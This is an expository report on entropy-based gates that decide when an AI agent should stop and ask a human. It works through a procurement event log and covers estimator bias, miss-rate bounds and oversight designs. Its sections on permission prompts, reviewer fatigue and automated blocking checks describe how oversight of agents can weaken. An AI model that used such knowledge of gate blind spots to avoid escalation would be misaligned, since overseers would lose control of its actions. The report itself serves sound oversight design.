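# Using the entropy of next-action distributions to decide when an AI agent should ask a human

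## Agents, next-action distributions and the choice between acting and asking

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a working definition of an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other software or sending messages to other agents. Organisations now give such agents work that takes many steps, and for each step somebody has to decide whether the agent may act alone or should first ask a person. An entropy gate is one rule for making that decision. It uses Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory of how widely probability is spread over a set of options. If one next step is far more likely than the rest, the entropy is low and the agent goes ahead. If many steps are about equally likely, the entropy is high, and the agent stops and lets a human decide.

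In the purchasing records of a multinational paints and coatings company, *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) counts 1,379 cases in which an employee had just changed the approval on a purchase order for a high-value item. Staff went on to do many different things. The entropy of their next steps was 3.07 bits, about the same as for eight equally likely options. A program that took over at this point could take the step staff chose most often, or it could ask a person first. At that entropy, even the most common step may have followed only about one time in eight.

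### The terms

A *case* is one run of a workflow, from first step to last. An *action* is a possible next step, such as recording a delivery or clearing an invoice. The *state* is the description of the situation that the choice of action depends on. A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state, and the probabilities for one state are that state's *next-action distribution*. *Escalation* means stopping before a step and passing the decision to a human.

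Of these, the state needs the most care. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) writes a policy as a function of the agent's whole history of observations and actions. Whole histories almost never repeat, so we can't count which actions usually follow a given one. A state is a compressed history, coarse enough to recur. Someone has to choose which details to keep, and the details they drop can no longer affect the probabilities.

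### The procurement log

The purchasing records come from the 2019 Business Process Intelligence (BPI) Challenge, a contest run by the International Conference on Process Mining. (Process mining is the study of how organisations work, using event logs from their software.) According to ICPM (2019), the log covers orders submitted in 2018 at some of the company's 60 subsidiaries. Each line item on a purchase order is a separate case, so the 76,349 purchase documents contain 251,734 cases. Across these cases, 607 people and 20 automated batch users generated 1,595,923 events of 42 kinds, called activities.

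Cases have a mean of 6.34 events and a median of 5, but some are much longer. Pal and Bhattacharya report a 99th percentile of 24 events and one case with 990. Some cases are long for ordinary business reasons. In ICPM's example, a single line item for rent produces twelve receipt messages a year, each with its own invoice, and a line item for logistics may produce hundreds. The last event of a case has no successor, so the log contains about 1.34 million observed choices of a next step, somewhat fewer than its number of events.

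To turn this into states, Pal and Bhattacharya describe each moment in a case by five things:

- the current activity;
- the item type;
- a flag for whether the company checks the invoice against a recorded delivery (goods-receipt-based invoice verification);
- a value bin, which sorts the cumulative net worth recorded for the item into zero, low, mid, high or very high;
- the actor class, human or system.

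The state in the opening example is therefore an approval change made by a person on a standard item in the high-value bin, without goods-receipt-based verification. Defining the state by activity alone gives 42 states. Adding item type and the verification flag gives 190, and then adding value and actor gives 668.

When the flag is on, the goods come first and the invoice has to match them. ICPM's description allows several arrangements when it is off: the invoice may arrive before the goods and stay blocked until they come, the item may need no goods receipt, or it may be a consignment item whose invoices belong to a separate process. A second field in the log, which records whether an item needs a goods receipt, would help to tell these apart, but it is not among the five components, so the distinction has to come from item type.

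The probabilities are plain frequencies. Write $N(s,a)$ for the number of times action $a$ followed state $s$ in the log, and $N(s)$ for the number of times anything followed it. Then

$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)}.$$

When the state is defined by the activity alone, 66% of the events that record an invoice's arrival lead directly to clearing the invoice, which is the payment step. Creating a purchase requisition item leads to creating a purchase order item 99% of the time. The same log therefore contains steps that are nearly automatic and steps, like the approval change, after which the next action varies widely.

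The scatter is harder to interpret than to compute. ICPM notes that the log leaves out the approval workflow for orders and invoices. The log records the approval change as an event but probably omits much of what surrounded it, so two clerks who seem to have treated the same situation differently may have faced different situations. The state also does not include earlier steps, so an item with three price changes and an item with none look identical if the five components match.

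### One name for three different objects

People use "next-action distribution" for the frequencies of actions in a log, the output of a trained policy, and the probabilities that a language model assigns to its own candidate actions. The same formula gives the entropy of each, but the results mean different things.

A wide distribution in a log means that people (or, in this log, people and batch programs) differed in what they did next. It describes past practice but doesn't show whether that practice was good. *Prescriptive Business Process Monitoring for Recommending Next Best Actions* (2020) took a random tenth of the same purchasing log, limited to sequences of 30 events or fewer, and built a program that recommends next steps according to a performance measure, the time a case takes to complete. The quickest next step can differ from the usual one, so a narrow distribution may only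 reflect a slow habit that everybody shares.

A policy can also get its probabilities from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts probability towards the actions that earned more. The trained policy gives a distribution for any state, including states no employee ever met. A wide distribution means that the policy favours no single action, perhaps because several actions earn similar rewards or because training has not separated them yet. Developers also manage the spread deliberately, because a policy that never varies its actions stops discovering better ones. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) reports that the entropy of language models under reinforcement learning often collapses early in training and stays low, though it also documents agents whose entropy rises sharply again in cycles. A narrow distribution may therefore be a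 by-product of the training method, so it is weak evidence that the policy has learned which action is right.

With a language model, a wide spread means that the model is uncertain which action to take. Estimating the distribution takes some work, because the model assigns probabilities to fragments of text (tokens) and one action can be worded in many ways. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main methods. The first is to read the token probabilities directly, if the provider exposes them. The second is to run the model several times on the same situation and count how often the answers agree, preferably after grouping answers that mean the same thing, so that "pay the invoice" and "clear the invoice" count as one action. The third is to ask the model to state its confidence. A stated confidence is a single number about a single action,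 so it yields no entropy unless the model also gives numbers for the alternatives. It may also be of little use, since in the paper's experiments agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken.

An auditor can compute the log's distribution for all 668 states before any agent exists, but nobody can list a language-model agent's distributions beforehand, because the agent produces them as it meets each situation. Foster distinguishes generating a course of action from a goal at run time, as these agents do, from executing a policy that designers fixed in advance.

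These objects can overlap. A language model trained with reinforcement learning on agent tasks is also a policy, and its token probabilities reflect both its original language-model training and the reinforcement learning. *ExpSeek* (2026), which studies entropy as a signal for when web-browsing agents should seek help from stored experience, notes that work on reasoning uses entropy to measure uncertainty, while in reinforcement learning it also reflects how varied the model's samples are.

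The log's distribution and the agent's own distribution can also have very different entropies at the same step. Pal and Bhattacharya build a simulated agent that always takes the most frequent action in the log, unless the gate stops it. At the approval change, the log's distribution has an entropy of 3.07 bits. Without the gate, the agent's own distribution would have an entropy of zero, because the agent would take the same action every time. A gate that used the agent's distribution would therefore never fire, while one that used the log's would fire at this step for any threshold below 3.07 bits. Anyone who proposes an entropy gate has to specify which distribution it uses.

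### Where the human comes in

Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, find three common arrangements for human review. The agent may pause for approval before every potentially consequential action. It may act first and show the results for inspection afterwards. Or it may run alone under normal conditions and halt when a specific signal appears. (This list is not exhaustive. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observed software developers who also did much of their oversight before the agent started, by setting limits and drafting plans together with it.)

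Requiring approval before every action can be less safe than it looks, because people approve dangerous actions too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, which alone proves little because most of the commands are presumably harmless. Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work through a coding session and, once in each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its product, and the testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, so the exact rates may not carry over to clerks who answer for real invoices.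 The decline within a session is harder to dismiss, since people who had already seen 50 prompts had mostly stopped reading them. Users of the same product reject 39% of plans, which come up less often.

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards spares people interruptions and suits work that can be undone, but it comes too late for anything else. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that when an agent asks only after committing an irreversible action, the exchange is notification rather than control. How much this matters depends on the work. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents that use its models, a language model classed only 0.8% as irreversible. Purchasing includes some steps that are at least awkward to reverse, such as paying a supplier.

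The remaining option is to halt on a signal, as an entropy gate does. Zhou and colleagues list sensitive data, irreversible operations and confidence below a threshold as typical signals. The entropy gate is similar to the confidence threshold, in that it escalates a step when the entropy of the next-action distribution exceeds a set level. Unlike signals about consequences, it takes no account of what an action would do. Anthropic's replacement for the permission prompts, by contrast, is an automated check that blocks actions which look irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment, however sure the agent may be of them. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) includes both high stakes and the need for contextual judgment or clarification among the reasons for review, but entropy can indicate only the need for judgment or clarification.

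Agents already decide for themselves when to ask. When Anthropic's coding agent stops of its own accord, the most common reason, at 35% of stops, is to offer the user a choice between approaches, which is roughly the situation that high entropy should pick out. But how readily an agent stops depends on the model. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) compared language models on decisions where they could either act or hand over to a human, and found that the threshold for handing over varies widely even within one family. It differed by 25 percentage points between two sizes of Qwen3.5, and by 38 between GPT-5-mini and the smaller GPT-5-nano. Model size did not predict which model had the higher threshold. With an entropy gate, the organisation can choose the threshold itself and document it.

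It still has to take the reviewers into account when picking one. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) works out the best policy for agents that share one human, who is available only intermittently and answers at most one question per period. Whether an agent should ask therefore depends partly on what the other agents need. An entropy gate, in its basic form, evaluates one step at a time and does not account for other agents' questions.

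### What the procurement study tests

Pal and Bhattacharya apply a gate of this type to the purchasing log, with added conditions on the number of past examples and the money involved. They audit the log with the simulated agent described above and do not test a deployed agent or use a language model. They sort the cases by completion time, compute the frequencies from the first 80% (201,387 cases), and run the simulated agent on the remaining 50,347. At each step the agent either escalates or names the action that was most frequent in the earlier cases. A named action counts as a success if it is the next one in the log.

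In this study, an action counts as correct if it matches what the company's staff or systems did next. If a clerk made a mistake that the simulated agent would have avoided, the agent loses the point. If two next steps would have served equally well, the agent gets credit only for the one in the record. The agent also never faces the results of its own choices, because the log has no record of what would have followed an action nobody took. After a mismatch, the test resumes from the next recorded state, whereas a live agent that misread an invoice at step two would carry the error into step three. The paper acknowledges these limits and calls the evaluation imitation-style. It is a reasonable way to find out, before buying or building anything, where a company's past practice is regular enough for a program to copy.

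## Shannon entropy as a measure of how ambiguous the next step is

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) introduced Shannon entropy as a tool for sending messages. Shannon wanted to account for, among other things, how much less a sender has to transmit when a message's statistical structure makes the next symbol easier to predict. If we treat an agent's next action as the symbol, the same formula measures how hard that action is to predict.

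### The formula

For a state $s$, the entropy of the next-action distribution is

$$H(s) = \sum_a \hat{\pi}(a \mid s)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{\hat{\pi}(a \mid s)}.$$

The logarithm gives the surprise of an action in bits. A certain action has a surprise of 0, an action with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and one with probability 1/100 has about 6.6. Entropy is the average surprise, with each action weighted by its probability. Three cases are easy to do by hand:

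- One certain action: 1 × 0 = 0 bits.
- A fair choice between two: (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 1) = 1 bit.
- Four equally likely actions: 4 × (0.25 × 2) = 2 bits.

Entropy reaches its maximum, $\log_2 K$ bits, when all $K$ actions are equally likely. For the 42 activities in the procurement log, the maximum is 5.39 bits. Many papers use the natural logarithm instead, which gives entropy in nats, so a threshold is ambiguous without its unit. An entropy of 2 bits corresponds to four equally likely actions, while 2 nats corresponds to about 7.4.

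The entropy sum has to run over actions, which takes some care with a language model. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) uses an agent that can call any of 16 tools or reply to the user, which gives it 17 legal actions. It takes the probability that the model starts a tool call and divides it among the 16 tools according to the probabilities of their names. The entropy can't exceed $\log_2 17$, or 4.09 bits.

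Entropy does not depend on which action has which probability. If staff pay an invoice 90% of the time and block it 10% of the time, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and it would be the same if they blocked it 90% of the time and paid it 10% of the time. The robustness paper therefore interprets changes in entropy together with the identity of the most likely action and how probability is divided among groups of actions.

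### The effective number of options

A distribution with an entropy of $H$ bits is as spread out as $2^H$ equally likely actions, so 1 bit corresponds to two options and 2 bits to four. The approval change that opened the report has an entropy of 3.07 bits, which corresponds to about 8.4 equally likely actions.

Research on language models uses the same quantity for the next piece of text. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) calls it perplexity and explores more continuations at points where entropy is higher. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) calls its version the branching factor and averages it over a whole text. This average describes a model's general behavior, but deciding whether to ask a human at a particular step requires the value at that step.

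The effective number of options is a useful translation of entropy, but it isn't a literal count of the likely actions. Suppose one action has probability 0.7 and thirty others have 0.01 each. The entropy is 2.35 bits, or 5.1 effective options, even though one action is far more likely than the rest and the other thirty are equally unlikely.

### What normalising gains and loses

Raw entropy can miss ambiguity in states that offer few actions. The entropy of four actions can't exceed 2 bits, so a 2-bit entropy threshold (one of the settings that Pal and Bhattacharya report) never stops the agent in a state with four actions. It lets the agent act even if all four are equally likely and the one it picks is wrong three times in four.

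Entropy is usually normalised as $H/\log_2 K$, where $K$ is the number of available actions, so that it runs from 0 when one action is certain to 1 when all are equally likely. In *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy*, Bonetta, Merler and colleagues (2026) use normalised entropy to decide when a small policy, still in training, should ask a larger model for advice. They normalise to keep the measure between 0 and 1 for any set of actions. If every state in an environment offers the same $K$ actions, dividing by $\log_2 K$ rescales the entropy but doesn't change how the states rank.

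When the number of actions $K$ varies between states, dividing entropy by $\log K$ also changes how the states rank, sometimes for the worse. A tie between two actions and a tie between eight both score 1, although the most likely action is wrong half the time in the first case and seven times in eight in the second. A 90/10 split between two actions scores about 0.47, and so does a distribution with one action at 0.7 and thirty at 0.01 each, where the most likely action is wrong three times as often.

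The normalised score also depends on what $K$ counts. If $K$ counts the actions seen after a given state, one stray event can change the score a lot. For example, a state with two tied actions scores 1. Adding a third action that follows once in a thousand times barely raises the raw entropy, from 1 bit to 1.01, but lowers the normalised score to 0.64, because the maximum rises from 1 bit to 1.58. Setting $K$ to all 42 activities in every state avoids this problem but brings back the blind spot, since a two-way tie then scores only 0.19. The best basis for $K$ would be a list of the actions that company rules allow in each state, but an event log doesn't contain one.

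### Top probability and margin

The top probability and the margin are simpler measures of how clear a choice is. The top probability, $m(s)$, is the probability of the most likely action. If the agent always takes that action and the probabilities are right, it will be wrong with probability $1 - m(s)$, which we call the miss rate. The margin is the difference between the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely actions.

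With two actions, all three measures rank states in the same order. As the more likely action's probability rises from 0.5 to 1, the entropy falls steadily from 1 bit to 0 and the margin grows from 0 to 1. With more than two actions, the measures can rank states very differently.

| Next-action distribution | Entropy (bits) | Miss rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.00 |
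| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.97 | 40% | 0.20 |
| 0.6 and eight actions at 0.05 | 2.17 | 40% | 0.55 |
| 0.4 and three actions at 0.2 | 1.92 | 60% | 0.20 |
| 0.7 and thirty actions at 0.01 | 2.35 | 30% | 0.69 |

The two distributions with a 0.6 favourite have the same miss rate, but one has more than twice the entropy of the other. The mismatch is worse between the first row and the last, where the distribution with lower entropy has the higher miss rate. A gate set at 2 bits lets the agent choose between two equally likely actions in the first state but stops it in the last, where it would have been right 70% of the time. It also passes the distribution with a 0.4 favourite, which has the highest miss rate in the table.

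To see where the disagreement comes from, split the entropy into two parts. Write $\varepsilon = 1 - m(s)$ for the miss rate and $h(\varepsilon)$ for the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$. Then

$$H(s) = h(\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\, H_{\text{rest}},$$

where $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy among the remaining actions once we know that the favourite was wrong. The first part measures uncertainty about whether the favourite is right. The second measures how varied the alternatives are. For the 0.6 favourite with eight equal rivals, the first part is 0.97 bits and the second is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 bits. With a single rival the second part is zero.

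That second part depends on how finely the log divides its actions. The procurement log has separate activities for changing a price, a quantity, a payment term and a storage location. If an analyst merged eight such rare activities into one called "change the order", the entropy in the third row of the table would drop from 2.17 to 0.97 bits, but predicting the most likely next action would be wrong just as often.

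Joshi, Porikli and Papanikolopoulos (2009), in *Multi-Class Active Learning for Image Classification*, found the same problem when choosing the most confusing images for a person to label for a classifier. In their illustration with ten classes, one image has two classes nearly tied and an entropy of 1.34, while another has a clearer favourite and an entropy of 1.69. Ranking by entropy would send the second image to the person, although the classifier is more confused about the first. The paper attributes this to the small probabilities of "unimportant classes" and proposes using the margin instead.

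Their argument assumes that improbable classes can be ignored, which is reasonable for any single class. But thirty actions at 1% each add up to a 30% chance that the favourite is wrong, and this barely affects the margin. In the table, the 0.6 favourite is wrong 40% of the time whether it has eight small rivals or one large one, yet the margin makes it look much safer against the eight, and entropy makes it look much more dangerous. The margin is also 0.20 both for a favourite that is wrong 40% of the time and for one that is wrong 60% of the time. It is good for finding steps where a reviewer would face a plain choice between two actions, which is a narrower task than finding steps where the agent is likely to be wrong.

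If an agent always chooses its most probable action, that action's probability directly indicates how often the agent will be wrong. Whether a given error rate justifies a review depends on how serious the errors are and how much work the reviews take. Pal and Bhattacharya base their gate on entropy, but they use the top probability, $m(s)$, to predict their simulated agent's accuracy. Across entropy thresholds from 1 to 3 bits, these predictions differ from the agent's actual accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points.

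Entropy is easier to justify when the agent doesn't always take the favourite. The small policy that Bonetta and colleagues train, for example, draws its actions at random from its own distribution. If the right action also varies from case to case with those same probabilities, the chance that the two match is the sum of the squared probabilities. That is 52% for (0.6, 0.4) but only 38% for the 0.6 favourite with eight rivals. Spreading the remaining probability over more alternatives now lowers the chance of a match, because the agent sometimes picks one of them. The reversal in the table also disappears, since the chance of a match is 50% for the coin toss and 49% for the 0.7 favourite with thirty rare alternatives.

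All of these measures except the margin belong to one family. Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, use the Rényi entropies,

$$H_\alpha(s) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log_2 \sum_a \hat{\pi}(a \mid s)^\alpha,$$

in which a larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the likeliest actions. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 the formula becomes Shannon entropy. At $\alpha = 2$ it is the logarithm of one over the sum of squares. As $\alpha$ grows without limit it approaches $\log_2(1/m(s))$, called min-entropy, which depends on the favourite alone. A rule that stops the agent whenever the top probability falls below 25% is therefore also an entropy gate, with a threshold of 2 bits of min-entropy. In choosing $\alpha$, a designer decides how much the tail should matter.

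### How loosely entropy fixes the miss rate

If a state has 42 possible next actions and an entropy of exactly 2 bits, the chance that the most likely action is not the one taken can be anywhere from about 23% to 75%.

The lower end comes from Fano's inequality. *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (2012) dates it to 1952, with formal publication in 1961. The split formula above gives it almost immediately. Once the favourite is out, 41 actions remain, and their entropy can't exceed $\log_2 41$, or 5.36 bits. Hence

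$$H(s) \le h(\varepsilon) + 5.36\,\varepsilon.$$

The right-hand side grows with the miss rate over the range that matters here, so we can look for the smallest $\varepsilon$ that brings it up to 2 bits. At $\varepsilon = 0.20$ it is 1.79, which is too small. At 0.229 it is 0.776 + 1.227, or 2.00. No state with 2 bits of entropy and 42 actions can have a lower miss rate than that. Sason and Verdú show when the limit is reached exactly: the non-favourites must all be equally likely. Here that means one action at 77% and 41 others at about 0.56% each. (*Quantum information theory* proves the more general version, in which the guesser first observes some related fact, with the same device of separating the question of whether the guess was right from the question of what the answer was.)

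Entropy also sets an upper limit on the miss rate. If the most likely action has probability $m$, every action has a surprise of at least $\log_2(1/m)$. Entropy is the average surprise, so $H \ge \log_2(1/m)$, or $m \ge 2^{-H}$. At 2 bits, the most likely action must have a probability of at least 1/4, so the miss rate is at most 75%. Four equally likely actions reach this limit exactly.

Between whole numbers of options this simple limit is slightly too generous. The sharper one, which Sason and Verdú trace to Kovalevsky and to Tebbe and Dwyer, comes from a distribution that contains as many copies of the top probability as will fit, plus one smaller remainder. At 1.5 bits the simple argument allows a miss rate of 65%, but the most error-prone distribution that actually exists is (0.41, 0.41, 0.18), with 59%. Repeating both calculations for other entropies, still with 42 actions, gives these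 ranges:

| Entropy of the state (bits) | Lowest possible miss rate | Highest possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 11% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 59% |
| 2.0 | 23% | 75% |
| 3.0 | 38% | 88% |

An agent that acts only when entropy is below half a bit, and always takes the most probable action, will miss at most about one time in nine, provided the probabilities are right. From 1 bit upwards, the ranges of possible miss rates are wide and overlap heavily, so the most probable action can be more dependable in a state with 3 bits of entropy than in a state with 1 bit. The thresholds that Pal and Bhattacharya test, from 1 to 3 bits, all lie in that region. Real distributions may cluster well inside these ranges, and entropy may then track the miss rate much better than the table suggests, but someone has to check this for each workflow.

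If an auditor knows only the mean entropy over many steps, the overall miss rate is at most half that mean in bits, a bound that Sason and Verdú list among earlier results. A mean of 0.5 bits therefore allows a miss rate of up to 25%, compared with 11% for a single state with that entropy. The limit is higher for the mean because it can combine certain and uncertain steps. If half the steps are certain and the other half are coin tosses, the mean is 0.5 bits and a quarter of all steps are misses. A low mean can hide a large group of coin tosses, which is a good reason to apply the gate to each state separately.

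### Where entropy is highest in the procurement log

When the state is the activity alone, Pal and Bhattacharya find the highest next-step entropies after approval changes (3.19 bits), cancellations of a goods receipt (2.96 bits) and changes to the delivery indicator (2.88 bits). All three are departures from the ordinary sequence of order, delivery, invoice and payment. With the full five-part state, the top of the list is similar. Every entry concerns a standard item without goods-receipt-based invoice verification:

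| State | Value bin | Entropy (bits) | Past examples, $N(s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval change | High | 3.07 | 1,379 |
| Delivery-indicator change | Low | 3.01 | 573 |
| Price change | Very high | 2.88 | 658 |

Together these three states account for 2,610 of roughly 1.34 million next-step choices, or about 0.2%. They are the most ambiguous points in the process, but a gate that stopped only there would hardly ever stop anything. (A few hundred examples spread over a dozen or more possible actions also leave some error in the entropy itself.)

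Adding detail to the state can't raise the entropy on average, but the entropy of an individual state can still be higher. Delivery-indicator changes have an entropy of 2.88 bits when the state is the activity alone and 3.01 bits in the low-value state listed above, so the other delivery-indicator states must average less than 2.88 bits. An auditor who computed entropy by activity alone would slightly understate the ambiguity for the low-value items and overstate it, on average, for the rest.

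The approval change had an entropy of 3.07 bits, with up to 42 possible next activities. By the limits derived earlier, the most common one could have followed anywhere between 12% and 61% of the time. The agent should not act alone if the figure was 12%. At 61%, one activity would clearly be the most likely, but there would also be many rare alternatives, and a manager might reasonably want to see them before deciding.

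The probability of the most likely next step often leaves a wide range of possible entropies. Clearing directly follows 66% of invoice arrivals, but the entropy at that point could be anywhere from 0.92 to 2.75 bits. Whether a 2-bit gate stops this step depends on how the other 34% divides among the remaining activities. Only a very strong favourite keeps the range narrow. After a purchase requisition item is created, the favourite has a 99% probability, so the entropy can't exceed 0.14 bits, however the last 1% is distributed.

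### Entropy over a whole run

Some recent work on monitoring agents uses nearly the same name for a different quantity. Arigbabu (2026), in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, defines "action entropy" by applying Shannon's formula to all the actions an agent used during one or more complete runs, where each action's probability is its share of the total. If searches make up half of an agent's actions, searching has probability 0.5, regardless of the situation before each search.

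Action entropy can be high even when every step is certain. One of Arigbabu's test agents, built from artificial records, always follows the same two-step path. Its action entropy is 1 bit because each action makes up half the total, but anyone who knows which step has just happened can predict the next with certainty. A second agent, which draws up study plans, goes through the same five steps in all its recorded runs and scores 2.32 bits, the value for five equally common actions. A gate with a 2-bit threshold on action entropy would stop this agent, even though it never deviated from its routine in those runs.

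The action entropy of a run can be low even when one of its steps is highly ambiguous. For example, an agent might perform 99 routine readings and then have to choose between paying an invoice and blocking it, with no reason to favour either. The action entropy of that run is about 0.08 bits, but the entropy of the last step is 1 bit.

Arigbabu also defines a "trajectory entropy", which treats each complete sequence of actions as one outcome and measures how much the sequences vary between runs. It is zero for both fixed-path agents, so it distinguishes agents that repeat one sequence from agents whose sequences vary. It can't serve as an entropy gate, which needs the distribution for the current state before the agent acts, because it is known only after the runs are over and doesn't identify the step at which they diverged. Arigbabu offers both measures as descriptions for engineers looking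 for changes in behaviour, and warns that neither a high nor a low value is good in itself.

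## Support: whether there are enough past cases to trust the entropy

A state that occurred only once in the log has an estimated entropy of 0 bits, because the action staff took that time has a frequency of 100%. An entropy gate would therefore let the agent act alone at any threshold. The *support* of a state, $N(s)$, is the number of past examples behind its next-action distribution. When support is low, the entropy estimate tends to be too low as well, so the gate lets the agent act alone most readily in the states with the least evidence.

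### Why few examples look like a clear choice

Suppose a state has four equally likely next actions, so its true entropy is 2 bits, and the log contains two examples of it. With probability 1/4, both examples show the same action and the estimate is 0 bits. Otherwise they show different actions and the estimate is 1 bit. The average estimate is therefore 0.75 bits. It rises to 1.32 bits with four examples and to about 1.96 with fifty.

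The entropy estimate also can't exceed $\log_2 N$ bits, because $N$ examples contain at most $N$ different actions. A gate that stops the agent when the estimate exceeds 2 bits will therefore never stop it in a state with four or fewer examples, whatever staff did in them. With a 3-bit threshold, the same is true of states with eight or fewer.

Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, calls the entropy formula applied directly to observed frequencies the plug-in estimate. On average, this estimate is too low unless a single outcome is certain. The entropy function curves downwards like an arch, so averaging the entropies of several noisy versions of a distribution gives less than the entropy of the distribution itself. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves this briefly using Jensen's inequality. Most of the shortfall comes from actions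 that never appear in the sample. In an example from *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025), unseen outcomes account for most of the shortfall even though they come up only about 5% of the time.

Replacing entropy with the top probability doesn't help, because that estimate also makes the agent seem more certain than it should be. In the two-example case above, the most common action has an average observed frequency of 62.5%, although its true probability is 25%.

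Error bars don't give much warning either. Paninski shows that with few examples the plug-in estimate is far too low but varies little from sample to sample, and that standard confidence intervals drastically understate the error. An auditor who repeated the estimate on several small samples would get similar answers, all of them too low.

### What a correction can repair

The Miller-Madow correction adds an approximation of the missing entropy back to the estimate:

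$$\frac{K-1}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits},$$

where $K$ is the number of actions that can follow the state. For 10 actions and 50 examples it is 9 / (100 × 0.693), or about 0.13 bits. That would matter only for a state close to the threshold.

Paninski also gives a limit on the average shortfall, which in bits is $\log_2(1 + (K-1)/N)$. We can use it to check the most ambiguous states in the procurement log. Even if all 42 activities could follow, the limit is 0.04 bits for the approval change, with its 1,379 examples, and 0.10 bits for the delivery-indicator change, with 573. Their estimates, 3.07 and 3.01 bits, are close enough that the true order could be the reverse, but no correction would turn either into a clear choice. At 50 examples the limit is 0.86 bits with 42 possible actions, which is enough to carry a state across most thresholds. (The typical error is probably much smaller, since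 the 668 states have on average about five observed next actions each.)

Since $K$ is unknown, people usually count the distinct actions in the sample instead, but this leaves out the unseen actions that cause the problem. With a single example, the observed $K$ is 1, the correction is zero, and the estimate stays at 0 bits.

Other corrections try to estimate what the sample is missing, usually with Good-Turing estimation. An example whose action appears nowhere else in the sample would have shown a new action if it had been drawn last. The share of such examples, $f_1/n$, therefore estimates the probability that the next example will show a new action.

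This also matters for language-model agents, because developers often estimate an agent's distribution by running the model a handful of times. Suppose ten runs propose four different actions, with counts of 6, 2, 1 and 1. The plug-in entropy is 1.57 bits, and the Miller-Madow correction raises it to 1.79. Two of the ten runs proposed an action that no other run did, so the estimated probability that another run would propose a new action is 20%. The Chao-Shen estimator reduces the observed frequencies by 20%, then gives extra weight to rare actions to account for similarly rare ones that the sample missed, which gives 2.05 bits. With a threshold of 2 bits, the agent would act under the first two estimates but stop to ask a human under the third.

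McCabe, Melamed and colleagues tested such corrections on five language models and four sets of questions in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025). They took ten samples per question, a common number in this research, grouped the answers by meaning, and compared the resulting estimates with a reference estimate that used 100 samples and the models' own probabilities. Chao-Shen had a smaller mean squared error than the plug-in estimate in all 20 combinations of model and question set, and their own variant had the smallest. For one model on biomedical questions, the error was 1.79 with the plug-in estimate, 1.10 with Chao-Shen and 0.69 with their variant. The reference is itself an estimate, but that seems unlikely to explain such a consistent result.

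The bias matters less for some uses of entropy. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) estimates entropy from only five completions per reasoning step, so the Miller-Madow correction can add up to 0.4 nats (0.58 bits). But the paper tests whether entropy falls from one step to the next, and much of the bias cancels in the difference. A gate compares the entropy with a fixed threshold, so the bias does not cancel.

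The corrections become unreliable when data are very sparse. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compares several of them on mutual information, which is calculated from entropies and cannot be negative. Where data were sparse, the Miller-Madow correction averaged 3.7 bits and made the estimates negative. According to the paper, this method at least "fails visibly", whereas the others, including Chao-Shen, fail without any obvious sign of error. Paninski proves that no estimator converges on the true entropy if the number of possible outcomes outgrows the number of examples fast enough.

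An entropy gate therefore needs a separate test for support. The gate in the procurement study, for example, also requires a minimum number of past examples. Without such a test, an entropy gate lets the agent act without asking a human in the states with the least evidence.

### Blind mass

Support describes one state. To judge a whole workflow, we need to know how much of the work falls in states with too little of it. Pal and Bhattacharya measure this with two sums. Write $n$ for the number of observed choices in the log and $\tau$ for the minimum number of examples. The *state blind-spot mass* is

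$$B_n(\tau) = \sum_s \frac{N(s)}{n}\,\mathbf{1}\{N(s) < \tau\},$$

where the last factor is 1 if the state has fewer than $\tau$ examples and 0 otherwise. The *state-action blind mass* applies the same test to each pair of a state and an action:

$$B_n^{SA}(\tau) = \sum_{s,a} \frac{N(s,a)}{n}\,\mathbf{1}\{N(s,a) < \tau\}.$$

For the full procurement log, the results at a minimum of 1,000 examples are:

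| State description | States | State-action pairs | State blind-spot mass | State-action blind mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity only | 42 | 498 | 0.0021 | 0.0324 |
| Adding item type and verification flag | 190 | 1,217 | 0.0212 | 0.0681 |
| Adding value and actor as well | 668 | 3,262 | 0.0460 | 0.1253 |

The log has 1.6 million events, but with the most detailed states, about one step in eight was an action that staff or systems had taken fewer than 1,000 times in that state.

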